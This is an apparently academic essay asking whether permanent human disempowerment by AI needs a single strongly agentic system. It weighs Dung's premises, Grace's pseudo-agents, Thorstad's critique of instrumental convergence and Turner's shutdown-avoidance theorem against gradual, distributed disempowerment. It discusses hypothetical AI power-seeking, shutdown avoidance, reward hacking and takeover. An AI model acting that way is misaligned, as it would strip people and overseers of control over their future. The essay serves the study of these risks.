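# Does human disempowerment by AI require a single strongly agentic system?

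## The disempowerment argument and the two senses of "agent"

Permanent human disempowerment is one outcome that philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have in mind when they call AI an existential risk. It means that humanity is, for good, unable to determine its own future. It includes extinction, but also a world in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, under arrangements they can no longer influence.

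The usual argument that AI will disempower humanity is based on the aims of AI systems. People will build very capable systems, some of those systems will have aims that nobody intended, and a capable system with almost any aim has a reason to gain power. Critics answer that the argument uses "agent" in a modest sense when it describes what people will build and in a more demanding sense when it predicts what those systems will do. One response to the critics grants that AI systems may never seek power over humanity, but holds that humanity could lose its power anyway, because many unambitious systems end up making the decisions that matter and competition keeps people from taking those decisions back. To judge that response, one first needs to understand the original argument in some detail.

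### Dung's five premises

The philosopher Leonard Dung published one of the most explicit versions in 2024. In paraphrase, its premises are these:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.
3. If someone builds such AI, someone will build a misaligned version of it, meaning a system that does not try to do what its designers want.
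4. If someone builds a misaligned version, at least one misaligned and capable system will try to disempower humanity permanently.
5. If a capable system tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

The conclusion follows deductively, so anyone who denies it must reject at least one premise. Dung also offers a softer reading, on which the conclusion is at least as probable as all five premises being true. It may be more probable, because humanity could lose its power in ways that the premises do not describe. For example, Dung notes that if small groups of ordinary citizens can one day build such systems, some groups may deliberately release a hostile one.

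Dung supports the first premise with an analogy and a trend. He argues that humans dominate other mammals because of their cognitive advantages, so a system far enough ahead of humans in the fields that confer power (scientific research, military strategy, hacking, persuasion) could dominate humans. It would not have to be superintelligent in every field. Software also has other advantages. Anyone with enough computing power to train a leading model has enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and people may voluntarily give those copies control of infrastructure. The trend is the steady improvement of language models with scale. Dung cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the computing power available for training the largest models will grow by about ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100.

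The second premise rests on the incentives to build more capable AI and the number of actors who will be able to build it. Companies and armed forces stand to gain a great deal from such systems. New algorithms leak and computing gets cheaper, so a capability that one laboratory has today will later be within reach of many governments and firms, and restraint by the leaders would not be enough. Dung thinks nuclear weapons are a poor precedent for restraint, because few people profit from a warhead and a weapons programme is hard to hide.

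On misalignment, he points to two engineering problems: specifying the right goals, and making a system pursue them in situations unlike those in its training. Developers now do both by trial and error. With a system capable of disempowering humanity, the first error could leave no chance to try again, and every developer in the world would have to avoid making it.

The argument for the fourth premise relies on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some subgoals, such as gaining power, are useful for a wide range of final goals. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips will make more of them if it controls more resources and if no human can switch it off. Dung compares this to what happened to gorillas. Hardly anyone aimed to shrink gorilla populations, but they shrank because people wanted space to live and took over the gorillas' habitat.

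The last premise is close to a tautology, for a reason that turns out to matter a good deal.

### Where trying comes in

None of the five premises contains the word "agent", but the argument introduces agency through the verb "try", most clearly in the fourth premise, where a misaligned system tries to disempower humanity. Dung also uses "try" to define "capable": an AI is capable of something if it would succeed if it tried. In his example, Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating him at chess, though Carlsen might choose to lose. This definition makes the fifth premise nearly trivial, since a system that would succeed if it tried, and does try, succeeds. The premise could be wrong only about the date.

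Every premise uses the word "capable", which Dung defines in terms of trying. The first premise is therefore that humanity could, if it tried, build AI that would permanently disempower humanity if the AI tried. Suppose that a million separate systems come to manage lending, hiring, procurement and news, and that their combined operation leaves people with no say over anything important. Suppose also that no single system could have brought this about by trying. Then none of them is capable of disempowering humanity in Dung's sense, and his first premise could be false in a world where his conclusion is true. The definition applies to this case only if the million systems together count as one thing that can try.

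In a thin sense, a thermostat tries to keep a room warm, but the fourth premise requires much more agency than that. Dung argues that a system will pursue a subgoal if it believes that it can achieve it, believes that achieving it would be useful, and expects that pursuing it would do little to set back its final goal. Because the last condition considers only the final goal, it excludes scruple, habit and lack of interest as reasons not to pursue the subgoal. The inference holds for a system that weighs every available means by its contribution to one goal or one set of goals, and Dung explicitly assumes that the AI is a powerful optimiser of this kind.

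Dung also recognizes that someone might deny it. Human motivation is messy. People have many drives that partly compete, and a person who could seize power may decline simply because they dislike attention. If advanced AI systems are messy in the same way, we can't straightforwardly infer that they will seek power on a massive scale. Dung replies that messiness makes a system's goals hard to predict but gives us no reason to expect them to be friendly, and that a drive for power might outweigh the others. He also thinks that current methods are evidence against messiness. In reinforcement learning, where developers train a system by rewarding the behaviour they want, the reward function looks like a final goal, and everything the system learns to do to get reward looks instrumental.

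The second of these replies is weaker than it looks. Developers use a reward function to shape a system, but the system may end up pursuing something else. In an experiment often discussed in this literature, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. The agent was certainly misaligned, but its behaviour isn't evidence that it strictly optimised the reward.

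### From thermostat to maximiser

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace gives the clearest account of what lies between a thermostat and a strict optimiser. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) She wrote two years before Dung and was responding to her own outline of the argument, but her reasoning also applies to Dung's.

Grace starts from the one precise notion of goal-directedness available, *utility maximisation*. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how good it is, and a utility maximiser always does whatever it expects to score highest. For many utility functions, such a system has an interest in controlling practically everything, because practically everything is a resource or an obstacle. Even goals that look compatible can conflict. If one agent wants all things to be red and another wants all things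 to be cubes, red cubes would satisfy both, but the agents become rivals if energy is so scarce that each project might fail for lack of it.

Grace denies that a system inclined toward an outcome must also have an interest in whatever would help bring it about. A system can tend to produce a result in a range of circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. She calls such systems *pseudo-agents*. Since exact utility maximisation is computationally intractable, every goal-directed thing that physically exists is a pseudo-agent, including people. Systems differ in how closely they approximate exact maximisation.

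Grace's illustration begins with an ordinary thermostat, followed by one with a better algorithm and then one that also operates the windows intelligently. A system much further along this range will take any cost-effective step to keep the room at 68 degrees, including upgrading the house, buying research and development, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire. Grace remarks that humans may not be very far along the range but are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

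Toward the near end she places what she calls weak pseudo-agents. Her example is a household robot that follows an enormous number of if-then rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north." The rules prescribe a motion for every state, and a good designer could choose the motions so that the house reliably ends up tidy. The robot has a goal in a useful sense, but nothing inside it searches for ways to make the house tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to discover strange new ones or to cope well in an unfamiliar house. Nor will it make itself better at tidying, unless some of its rules happen to trigger changes to its own rules.

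*Weak agency* is a tendency to bring about some result in a range of circumstances, without seeking every effective means to it. *Strong agency* is the consistent, long-range pursuit of a goal by whatever means serve it, including gaining power. Computer science has an older distinction between "weak" and "strong" agents, but the terms have different meanings there. *Active Inference* (2026) recounts that, around the turn of the century, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings defined an AI agent in the "weak" sense as software that runs independently, communicates with people, reacts to its surroundings and takes goal-directed initiative. They also gave a more demanding "strong" definition, which later researchers mostly dropped. A program could meet all four conditions of the weak definition and still be a ruthless maximiser, so the older terms can't be used to determine whether a system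 would seek power.

### The equivocation objection

The objection is that the disempowerment argument equivocates, using "agent" or "goal-directed" in one sense in one premise and in another sense in the next.

There is money in building goal-directed systems because customers want to hand over an objective and have the system work out the steps, rather than decide on each step and ask for it themselves. But as Grace points out, weak pseudo-agency already delivers much of that convenience. And if maximisers are as dangerous as the argument supposes, they will cause smaller problems that buyers notice long before they cause a catastrophe, since nobody can write down exactly what they want and a maximiser exploits every gap between the instruction and the wish. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.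 The level of agency that sells best would then be well below the maximum, but above what is best for society, because some of the side effects fall on people other than the buyer.

The reason Grace found for a goal-directed system to seek control of everything applies to maximisers, or to systems much like them. The tidying robot has no such reason, or has one only in the trivial sense that controlling everything would help it keep the house tidy.

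The argument is not well supported under either sense of "agent". If "goal-directed" means weak agency, it is plausible that people will build such systems but implausible that the systems will try to take over. If it means strong agency, a takeover attempt is plausible, but the claim that people will build such systems lacks support. In Dung's version, the problem lies between the second premise and the fourth. Commercial and military incentives support the building of highly capable systems, but the fourth premise requires optimisers.

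Besides economic demand, the pressure described by *coherence arguments* could also push systems toward the far end. These arguments purport to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards, and so has a reason to become more consistent and hence more like a maximiser. Grace accepts that this pressure is in roughly the right direction, but doubts that it must lead to any particular endpoint. Suppose an entity prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the inconsistency about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace says that such missteps are probably rarer than real improvements, but that an incoherent mind has to make its repairs while still incoherent.

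*Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a later AI Impacts page written mainly by Grace, restates the objection using the example of a horse. (AI Impacts is a research project on the long-run effects of AI.) A horse is weakly agentic and doesn't zealously optimise for anything, and it is plausibly worth much more to its owner than a horse that did. According to the page, people could perhaps build a zealous system, but they may also find it easy to avoid building one, or even quite hard to build one. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, and how much of it would create a problem is an unsettled quantitative question.

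The objection is that the argument lacks support. It leaves open that people will build strong agents, for instance because a few customers want them badly enough.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the fourth premise is doubtful even if we grant that advanced AI systems will be agents in some robust sense. David Thorstad, a philosopher and persistent critic of arguments for existential risk from AI, objects that "instrumental convergence" conflates three claims of very different strength.

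- *Goal Realization*: there are several things, power among them, that would raise the chance of achieving one's final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

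Most published statements of instrumental convergence, including Dung's, are statements of Goal Realization, but the argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad illustrates the difference with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to keep receiving a salary. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Whether money is useful to him can be judged one goal at a time, but what he will do to get it depends on all his goals together.

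This point is separate from the one about pseudo-agents. The tidying robot doesn't seek power because it doesn't search for means, whereas Thorstad's imagined agent may search very well and reject what it finds because the drawbacks are too great by its own standards. Even a perfect utility maximiser could do so if its utility function gave enough weight to leaving humans in charge. Anyone arguing from misalignment to takeover therefore has to specify how misaligned the system is. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but no threat. Thorstad suggests that the misalignment could be bad enough if the system either assigns far too little disvalue to human disempowerment or values some other goal so highly that a feasible amount of it outweighs that disvalue.

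He doubts that developers will produce such systems by accident, but his evidence is mixed. The documented cases of goals going astray involve very simple agents, like the key collector, and he is right that they are far from catastrophic. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence charged with curing cancer as fast as possible, it would give tumours to every living human to speed up the trials. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can identify what people would object to, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do over a long task with real resources. Dung had already granted that a misaligned system might reason expertly about ethics without being motivated by it.

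Some theorists have tried to close the gap with mathematics. The best-known attempt is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines at length. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how well the agent can expect to do from there on, averaged over the different rewards it might turn out to have:

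Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the current state, *V*\* is the total value of the best available course of action, γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only what the agent can still influence. Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures open from one state include a copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much power for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. A shutdown state leads only to itself and so offers the fewest futures, which is why the agent does better by staying switched on under most reward functions.

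In one of his objections, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander forever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. He argues that either developers can solve the problem by telling their systems about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that being in Dreamland is much like being switched off, and so counting states doesn't reliably predict what an agent would do. He adds that most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would have that person rob an old lady instead of helping her across the road, but it doesn't follow that decent people are lucky not to be robbers.

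The theorem also has a simpler limitation for the dispute about agency, which is that it covers only *optimal* behaviour, the most agentic end of Grace's range. It can't be used to predict how a horse or a system made of if-then rules will behave.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which Dung's argument resembles in overall structure, Joe Carlsmith aims to avoid reliance on "utility function maximization". He instead makes agency part of his premises: it will become feasible to build systems that are both powerful and agentic, and there will be strong incentives to do so. This removes the ambiguity from the wording, but the argument then depends on the incentives premise being true of the same kind of agent that later seeks power over humans.

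### Dung's answer: agency comes in degrees

In a note to his 2024 argument, Dung considers the objection that AI can disempower humanity only if it has agency, and that current systems have none. He replies that current systems differ from full agents only in degree. They already engage in reward hacking, finding ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted, and he thinks such behaviour could plausibly lead to disempowerment if the system were powerful enough. Sufficient agency might arise as other abilities improve, especially long-term planning and reasoning. If it does not, developers have incentives to build it in.

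The companion paper *Understanding Artificial Agency* addresses what these degrees measure. In it, Dung proposes that agency has five dimensions, so a system's agency is a profile instead of a single score.

| Dimension | What it measures | Bearing on power-seeking, according to Dung |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Whether the system keeps aiming for certain states and restores them after disturbance | Necessary: without goals, no systematic accumulation of power |
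| Autonomy | Whether it starts acting without a prompt, and learns for itself | Without it, hard to sustain a conflict with humans |
| Efficacy | Whether it affects the world without human help | Without it, humans who notice trouble can stop assisting |
| Planning | How far ahead it can make decisions that depend on one another | Probably needed to disempower humanity |
| Intentionality | Whether it acts for reasons and can reflect on them | Unclear; could make a system more dangerous or less |

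Dung further distinguishes two kinds of control within goal-directedness, and the distinction fits Grace's robot well. In *goal-directed control*, a system represents possible outcomes, their value and which actions lead to them, then picks the action with the highest expected value. In *habitual control*, it has learned that certain actions tend to pay off in certain situations and performs them without representing the outcome. Some forms of reinforcement learning produce habitual rather than goal-directed control, which rather undercuts the suggestion in his 2024 argument that reinforcement learning tends toward strict optimisers.

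Dung would call one system "more agentic" than another without qualification only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. Many comparisons will fail this test. For example, a rule-following household robot moves about and changes things without help but doesn't plan, while a system that drafts five-year strategies for a board of directors plans very well but relies on the directors to act. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, reach a similar view using seven capacities instead of five dimensions. They see no good reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner is an agent if it maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty, as long as we remember how limited its profile is. "Weak agency" thus covers a wide variety of systems, which can be weak agents for quite different reasons.

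The appeal to degrees only partly answers the equivocation objection. It refutes the crude claim that AI systems are tools and tools cannot have goals. But Grace's range from thermostat to maximiser is also a matter of degree, and she doubted whether the forces at work push systems far enough along it. Pointing out that the range is continuous does little to resolve that doubt.

The better argument that they do is about difficulty. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, set maximisation aside and call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved. A harmless system can meet some objectives, such as driving a car from one place to another. But people also want things that humanity cannot currently do, such as preventing every disease, and competition keeps making objectives harder. Once one party uses AI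 to place its election advertisements, the other party needs a system that can beat it. A system that reliably achieves what nobody has managed before must, almost by definition, find new routes. Jenner and Treutlein think most of those routes will include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

If this is right, customers who ask only for results will get something close to strong agency whether or not they want it. This fits Dung's expectation that agency will grow with planning ability. The doubtful step is from *new* routes to *power-seeking* routes. Jenner and Treutlein accept that there should be a safe way to reach a hard objective, and that they judge how hard the decisive objectives are from "fuzzy intuitions". So the direct defence of the fourth premise leaves open where on the range useful systems will settle, which is an empirical question.

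### A reply that does without the power-seeker

The other way to answer the objection is to grant it and suppose that all future AI systems are weak agents. Grace describes how such a world might look if she is right and the argument for catastrophe fails. AI systems proliferate. Some try to make money on the stock market, some make films, some direct traffic, some try to win an election for the Democrats, and some try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan and forecast, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because their makers didn't design them for that kind of behaviour. It is hard to say what any of them is ultimately trying to achieve, and they rarely do anything shocking.

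The reply is that humanity could permanently lose its power in precisely that world. Its main source is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who describe AI advancing and spreading without any sudden jump in capabilities. At present, they argue, the large systems by which societies run broadly serve human preferences, though imperfectly. Some of the mechanisms that keep them doing so depend on human involvement, and AI could weaken those mechanisms by taking over what people now do. As a reply to the equivocation objection, the idea can be reconstructed as four claims:

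1. Many AI systems, none of them a strong agent, can jointly produce large outcomes that none of them aims at and no human chose.
2. People will hand such systems the decisions by which humanity steers its future.
3. Competition penalises those who hold back.
4. Nobody will be able to undo the result.

Versions of the second and third claims had appeared earlier. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, AI Impacts' 2024 collection of the main arguments, includes one close to the second claim (AI becomes much better at making decisions, so most decisions go to AI, so humans lose control of the future) and one close to the third (competition can produce outcomes that every party dislikes, and AI will intensify competition). It lists both separately from the argument from agents with bad goals. The reconstruction adds the order, arranging these claims into a single argument that is supposed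 to reach Dung's conclusion without using his fourth premise.

The reply also doesn't need Dung's third premise, which is about misalignment, because here every system might do just what its designers want. It keeps most of the case for the second premise, including the commercial and military incentives and the large number of actors. But those incentives now have to explain only why people would build and use competent systems, which is what they explain best.

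The first claim is only that no individual system is a strong agent; something else involved could still be one. Chai and Railton note that an organised group can consist of agents and also be capable of agency itself, so a company that runs on a thousand weakly agentic programs may pursue a goal with some persistence. The humans involved also have their own aims.

The second and third claims overlap. If everyone delegated all their decisions willingly, the argument would not need competition. Competition matters because some people will see where delegation is leading and prefer to keep making their own decisions. Without a penalty for holding back, they could do so, and humanity would keep some of its influence through them.

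Most of the difficulty is in the fourth claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which treats accumulated delegation as one possible route to disempowerment, requires that people lose their influence over how AI operates and permanently lack realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on machines does not meet that standard, and neither does a temporary loss of human control. In Dung's argument, permanence needs little further argument, because a hostile system that had taken power would prevent humans from regaining it. Traffic controllers, film studios and retail planners have no such interest, and a gradual loss of influence gives people many chances to notice and reverse it. For that loss to be permanent, something other than an AI system's will to keep its power has to remove those chances.

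## What losing power means, and which forms need an agent

Dung describes the loss of human power in two senses, and the unambitious systems in Grace's imagined world could cause it in one sense much more easily than in the other.

### Two readings of Dung's conclusion

His definition counts humanity as disempowered if it is permanently unable to determine its own future, whatever the cause. This includes extinction, so a large enough asteroid would disempower humanity. His argument requires the cause to be AI, but a cause need not be an agent.

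Dung's account of the case in which people survive is narrower. All humans would stand to AI systems roughly as chimpanzees now stand to humans. The AI systems would have formed their goals independently of human wishes and would decide the conditions in which humans live. Dung adds in a note that the systems would have to use this power, not merely be able to. On this narrower reading, humanity loses its power to something that has goals and makes decisions.

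If none of the million systems that manage lending, hiring, procurement and news has a goal about how people should live, but people can never regain a say, the broad definition applies. It is much less clear that the narrow description does, because nothing has decided how people are to live.

Still, the narrow description requires less agency than it seems to. No human authority governs chimpanzees. Loggers, farmers, park rangers and zoo directors each make decisions that affect some of them, usually for reasons that have little to do with gaining power over chimpanzees. So the analogy requires decision-makers, but there can be many of them and none has to seek power. We can't infer much from it about how simple they could be, because loggers and rangers plan and reason far better than a household robot that follows if-then rules.

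Both readings assume that humanity has some control over its future, and some critics deny this. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it will happen anyway. They accept that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people. But they think it can still exercise control, as it did with the ozone layer. People noticed that the layer was thinning and banned the chemicals responsible, and it gradually recovered. One success hardly shows that humanity steers civilisation in general, but it does show that humanity has a collective capacity to set goals, revise them and act on them, which it could lose.

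Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court, the court becomes worse at deciding cases, but the systems that produced the evidence don't gain control of the court.

### Power over others and power to act

Whether a gain in power for AI means a loss for humans depends on the kind of power, as the philosopher Adam Bales explains in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). One party has *power-over* another to the extent that it can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things.

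One party can gain power-to without another losing any. If a researcher develops a cure for cancer, the resulting wealth lets the researcher do more, and better health lets the patients do more. Power-over is a relation in which one party is subject to another. Bales concludes that it has a "dual nature", meaning that whenever it empowers one party it disempowers another.

Having power over people does not always disempower them, as an example Bales borrows from the philosopher Amy Allen shows. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and promote their careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Strictly, only *domination*, which Bales defines as illegitimate power-over, always has a loser. He mostly stays neutral on what makes power-over illegitimate, but one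 factor he mentions is whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests.

The distinction exposes another equivocation besides the one about "agent". Instrumental convergence is a thesis about power-to, because it concerns means that help a system achieve its goals. AI systems gaining this kind of power doesn't imply that humans would have less. As Bales points out, inferring human disempowerment directly from AI empowerment switches from power-to in the premise to power-over in the conclusion. The argument must also show that AI systems would gain or use their power in ways that reduce human power. For example, a system that buys up scarce land leaves less for others, but a new mining technology might leave everyone with more metal.

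### Domination and the need for a dominator

Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment, one of which is domination. AI systems would dominate people if they forced people to work for them or used force to stop people from switching them off.

Of the three forms, this one most plausibly needs an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), neorepublicans, political philosophers who treat domination as the main threat to freedom, hold that only agents can dominate. An agent in this sense has a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. A group can be an agent if its members are organised to act together. The students in a lecture hall could drive out the professor if they all chose to, but they don't normally dominate the professor, because they have no shared intention. By the same reasoning, a million unconnected AI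 programs would not dominate humanity just because their combined effects were overwhelming.

Other theorists think that social structures can dominate too. On one reading of Marx, market forces dominate producers, who must make whatever is most profitable or go out of business, even if they think something else would be better to produce. A more recent example is a warehouse where an algorithm assigns workloads and cuts the hours of workers who fall short of its standards, or dismisses them. The workers typically have no way to contest its decisions. Neorepublicans reply that agents dominate *through* such systems, and that whoever installed the algorithm dominates the warehouse workers.

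In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) agrees that agents hold power-over and structures don't, but he sets a low bar for agency. Roughly, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls A. A program that applies fixed rules may be only a tool, in which case the people who put it in place hold the power. A system that learned its behaviour and works too fast and on too large a scale for its operators to control may hold power itself. Lazar thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users.

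None of Lazar's conditions requires a system to *seek* power, so a weakly agentic system could meet them, and could dominate people if its power over them were illegitimate. The neorepublican standard is harder to meet because it requires beliefs and desires to act on, which a robot made of if-then rules lacks in the relevant sense. But even by Lazar's less demanding standard, domination describes the distributed route poorly, because he holds that power matters less when it covers only a narrow range of someone's choices. If one system sets your working hours, another decides on your loan and a third picks your news, each has a small power over you, but it isn't obvious that together they dominate you.

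### Incapacitation and disenfranchisement

*Incapacitation* is the loss of a particular kind of power-to, the capacity to build a good life. People need food, shelter, social connections and something meaningful to do, and AI systems could undermine their ability to get these things. Bales's starkest example is a system with an insatiable goal that takes practically all resources and leaves too little for humans. But incapacitation doesn't require anyone to exercise power over anyone else, since a drought can also cause it.

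People can also lose abilities without anyone taking them away. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which people worked with an AI assistant that the researchers then withdrew without warning. On fraction problems, these participants solved 57% of the test questions, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant, and they gave up on more of them. Struggling with fractions is much less serious than being unable to build a good life, but the assistant was not competing with anyone for power.

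*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a more serious version, an extreme it calls "absolute disempowerment" in culture. Humans would become irrelevant to the production of culture and would no longer benefit from it. AI-driven content might exploit human weaknesses far more powerfully than today's social media does, and culture would serve "whatever objectives emerge from the interaction of AI systems", which need not be the objectives of any one system.

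*Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In Bales's example, humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People run their own planet, perhaps well, but have no say in the overall course of civilisation.

Bales describes disenfranchisement as AI systems playing the key role in determining how society develops or, more simply, as humans lacking influence over the shape of civilisation. These descriptions resemble the broad and narrow readings of Dung. The simpler one doesn't mention an agent. The other requires AI systems to have very large effects, but something can play the key role in an outcome without trying to bring it about, as a river does in shaping a valley. Weakly agentic systems could therefore disenfranchise humans in principle, if their effects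 prevented human choices from making a difference.

| Form | What people lose | Example | Must someone exercise power over them? | Could weakly agentic systems be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power | AI systems force people to work | Someone must at least hold it, unless structures can dominate | Yes by Lazar's standard, doubtful by the neorepublican one |
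| Incapacitation | The capacity to build a good life | AI systems take the resources people need | No | Yes, if there are enough of them |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the shape of civilisation | AI systems build a galactic civilisation while humans keep Earth | No | Yes, if their effects crowd out human influence |

### Many systems with narrow goals

Bales writes about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, so most of his discussion assumes systems that seek power. In his introduction, he briefly mentions another possibility, that the presence of AI systems in ever more settings might make the world too complex for people to understand or meaningfully shape.

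Bales contrasts goals by their scope. A stock-trading system with a *broadly scoped* goal might aim to make money, with more always being better and no limits on when or how. A *narrowly scoped* goal might be to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. Bales argues that a system with narrow goals would have little use for vast resources or the whole of civilisation, so incapacitation and disenfranchisement are more plausible if some systems have broad goals. Narrow scope is not quite the same as weak agency, because a system could try every available trick during its one minute. But it wouldn't be a strong agent, since nothing it did would be part of a long-range pursuit.

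The notes qualify this argument. Many systems with narrow goals might each use their power over humans in minor ways, and together they might incapacitate people, or disenfranchise humanity without aiming to. If enough of them each took a few resources, humans might not get what they need, just as locusts can strip an area of vegetation.

Bales also considers a coalition of systems with narrow goals, which could sign a binding contract to seize control of civilisation and use it for the benefit of all members. This case gives much less support to the view that disempowerment doesn't require a strong agent, because the coalition would act just as a strong agent does. The locusts are a better model for that view, since they strip the field without planning to.

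Bales does not develop the case, saying that modelling how so many systems would interact is a complex task that would need its own paper. He accepts that many systems with narrow goals might disempower humanity, but does not argue that they are likely to. The locust comparison also fits *permanent* disempowerment poorly, because plants usually grow back once the locusts have gone.

### When a few people rule by means of AI

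Suppose a small group of people uses obedient AI systems to take control of the world's governments. In Bales's terms, the group dominates almost everyone else, because it holds illegitimate power over them, and it may also incapacitate them by leaving them unable to build good lives. But humanity as a species is not disenfranchised, because Bales counts even the whims of a single dictator as human influence over civilisation.

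Dung's narrow description doesn't fit this case either, since it requires *all* humans to be at the mercy of AI systems. His broad definition fits only if "humanity" means people collectively. If it is enough that some humans determine the future, humanity still determines it. Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can have control where another has lost it. It therefore seems clearest to say that a few people have disempowered the rest. Dung also uses the word this way when he notes that humans can disempower other humans by controlling what they can do.

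The AI systems in this story can be very weak agents, such as rule-following programs for surveillance and policing. By Lazar's test they would not even hold power, because the rulers have effective control of them. Billions of people could therefore lose their power without a strongly agentic AI system. The case still involves strong agents, though, because the rulers pursue their goal over a long period by whatever means serve it.

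### When people live well but steer nothing

Now suppose everyone is healthy, prosperous and busy with things they enjoy, but nothing people want or do affects where civilisation is going. They are disenfranchised, though not incapacitated, and the broad definition applies to them if their condition is permanent.

Whether anything dominates people who have lost power depends on how they lost it. In one version, a benevolent superintelligence looks after them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that such a system would dominate humanity even if it never harmed anyone, because it could interfere in people's choices without regard to their interests. He compares these people to pets, which remain pets even when their owners are kind. His argument follows the neorepublican view that the capacity to interfere is enough for domination. Dung's narrow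 description is stricter because it requires the AI to use its power, so it would cover a superintelligence that managed human life kindly but not one that never intervened.

In another version, a great many systems, none of them superintelligent, supply food and electricity, and their interactions determine everything else. Sparrow's argument doesn't apply here, because it needs something that could choose to interfere. People in this world are like pets whose owner has died and left a reliable feeding machine. They still have no influence over civilisation, even without a master.

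Some readers will doubt that people who live so well are disempowered. Bales has a similar worry about the galaxy example, in which humans still maintain a flourishing civilisation on Earth. He thinks it is hard to separate what to call this condition from how bad it is, and leaves both questions somewhat open. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes a firmer position, defining disempowerment so that people can be permanently disempowered even if they survive and prosper materially. That fits Dung's broad definition, which depends on whether people determine the future rather than how comfortably they live in it.

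### What "permanent" adds

Researchers also use "disempowerment" for something much smaller. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations between people and AI assistants for "situational disempowerment" within a single chat. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, and talking to an assistant might push them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection. This could be a real loss for that person, but they might think it over the next day and change their mind.

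Permanent disempowerment differs from this because it concerns humanity as a whole and requires both a loss of influence and a permanent lack of realistic means to restore it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines meaningful influence as people's ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. This doesn't require supervising everything that AI systems do. People could keep the formal authority to do all this and still lose the influence, for instance if a parliament went on voting but its votes no longer changed anything.

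Two quantities help to keep the requirements apart. Let *H*(*t*) stand for how much effective influence humans have at time *t*, from 0 for none to 1 for a great deal. Let *F* be some hazardous process involving AI, such as the gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems, and let *Q* be the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence given that *F* occurs. Then

P(permanent loss of influence | *F*) = 1 − *Q*

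A low value of *H* describes the situation at one moment. Imagine two countries in which an AI administration makes every important decision. In one, the citizens can dismiss it after ten years, and in the other they never can. *H* might be equally low in both during those ten years, but only the second country has permanently lost its influence. A low value of *Q* means that a permanent loss is likely, but it may not have happened yet. There is no agreed way to measure either quantity. *H* also doesn't specify how influence is distributed, so it is unclear what value it would take in a world with one all-powerful dictator.

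Permanence is hard to establish for the same reason. Even a century without recovery would not prove that the loss was permanent. Proving that would require explaining why people could not regain their influence later, and evidence of how much they had lost would not be enough. The explanation might involve an agent that keeps people from power, but the definition doesn't require one.

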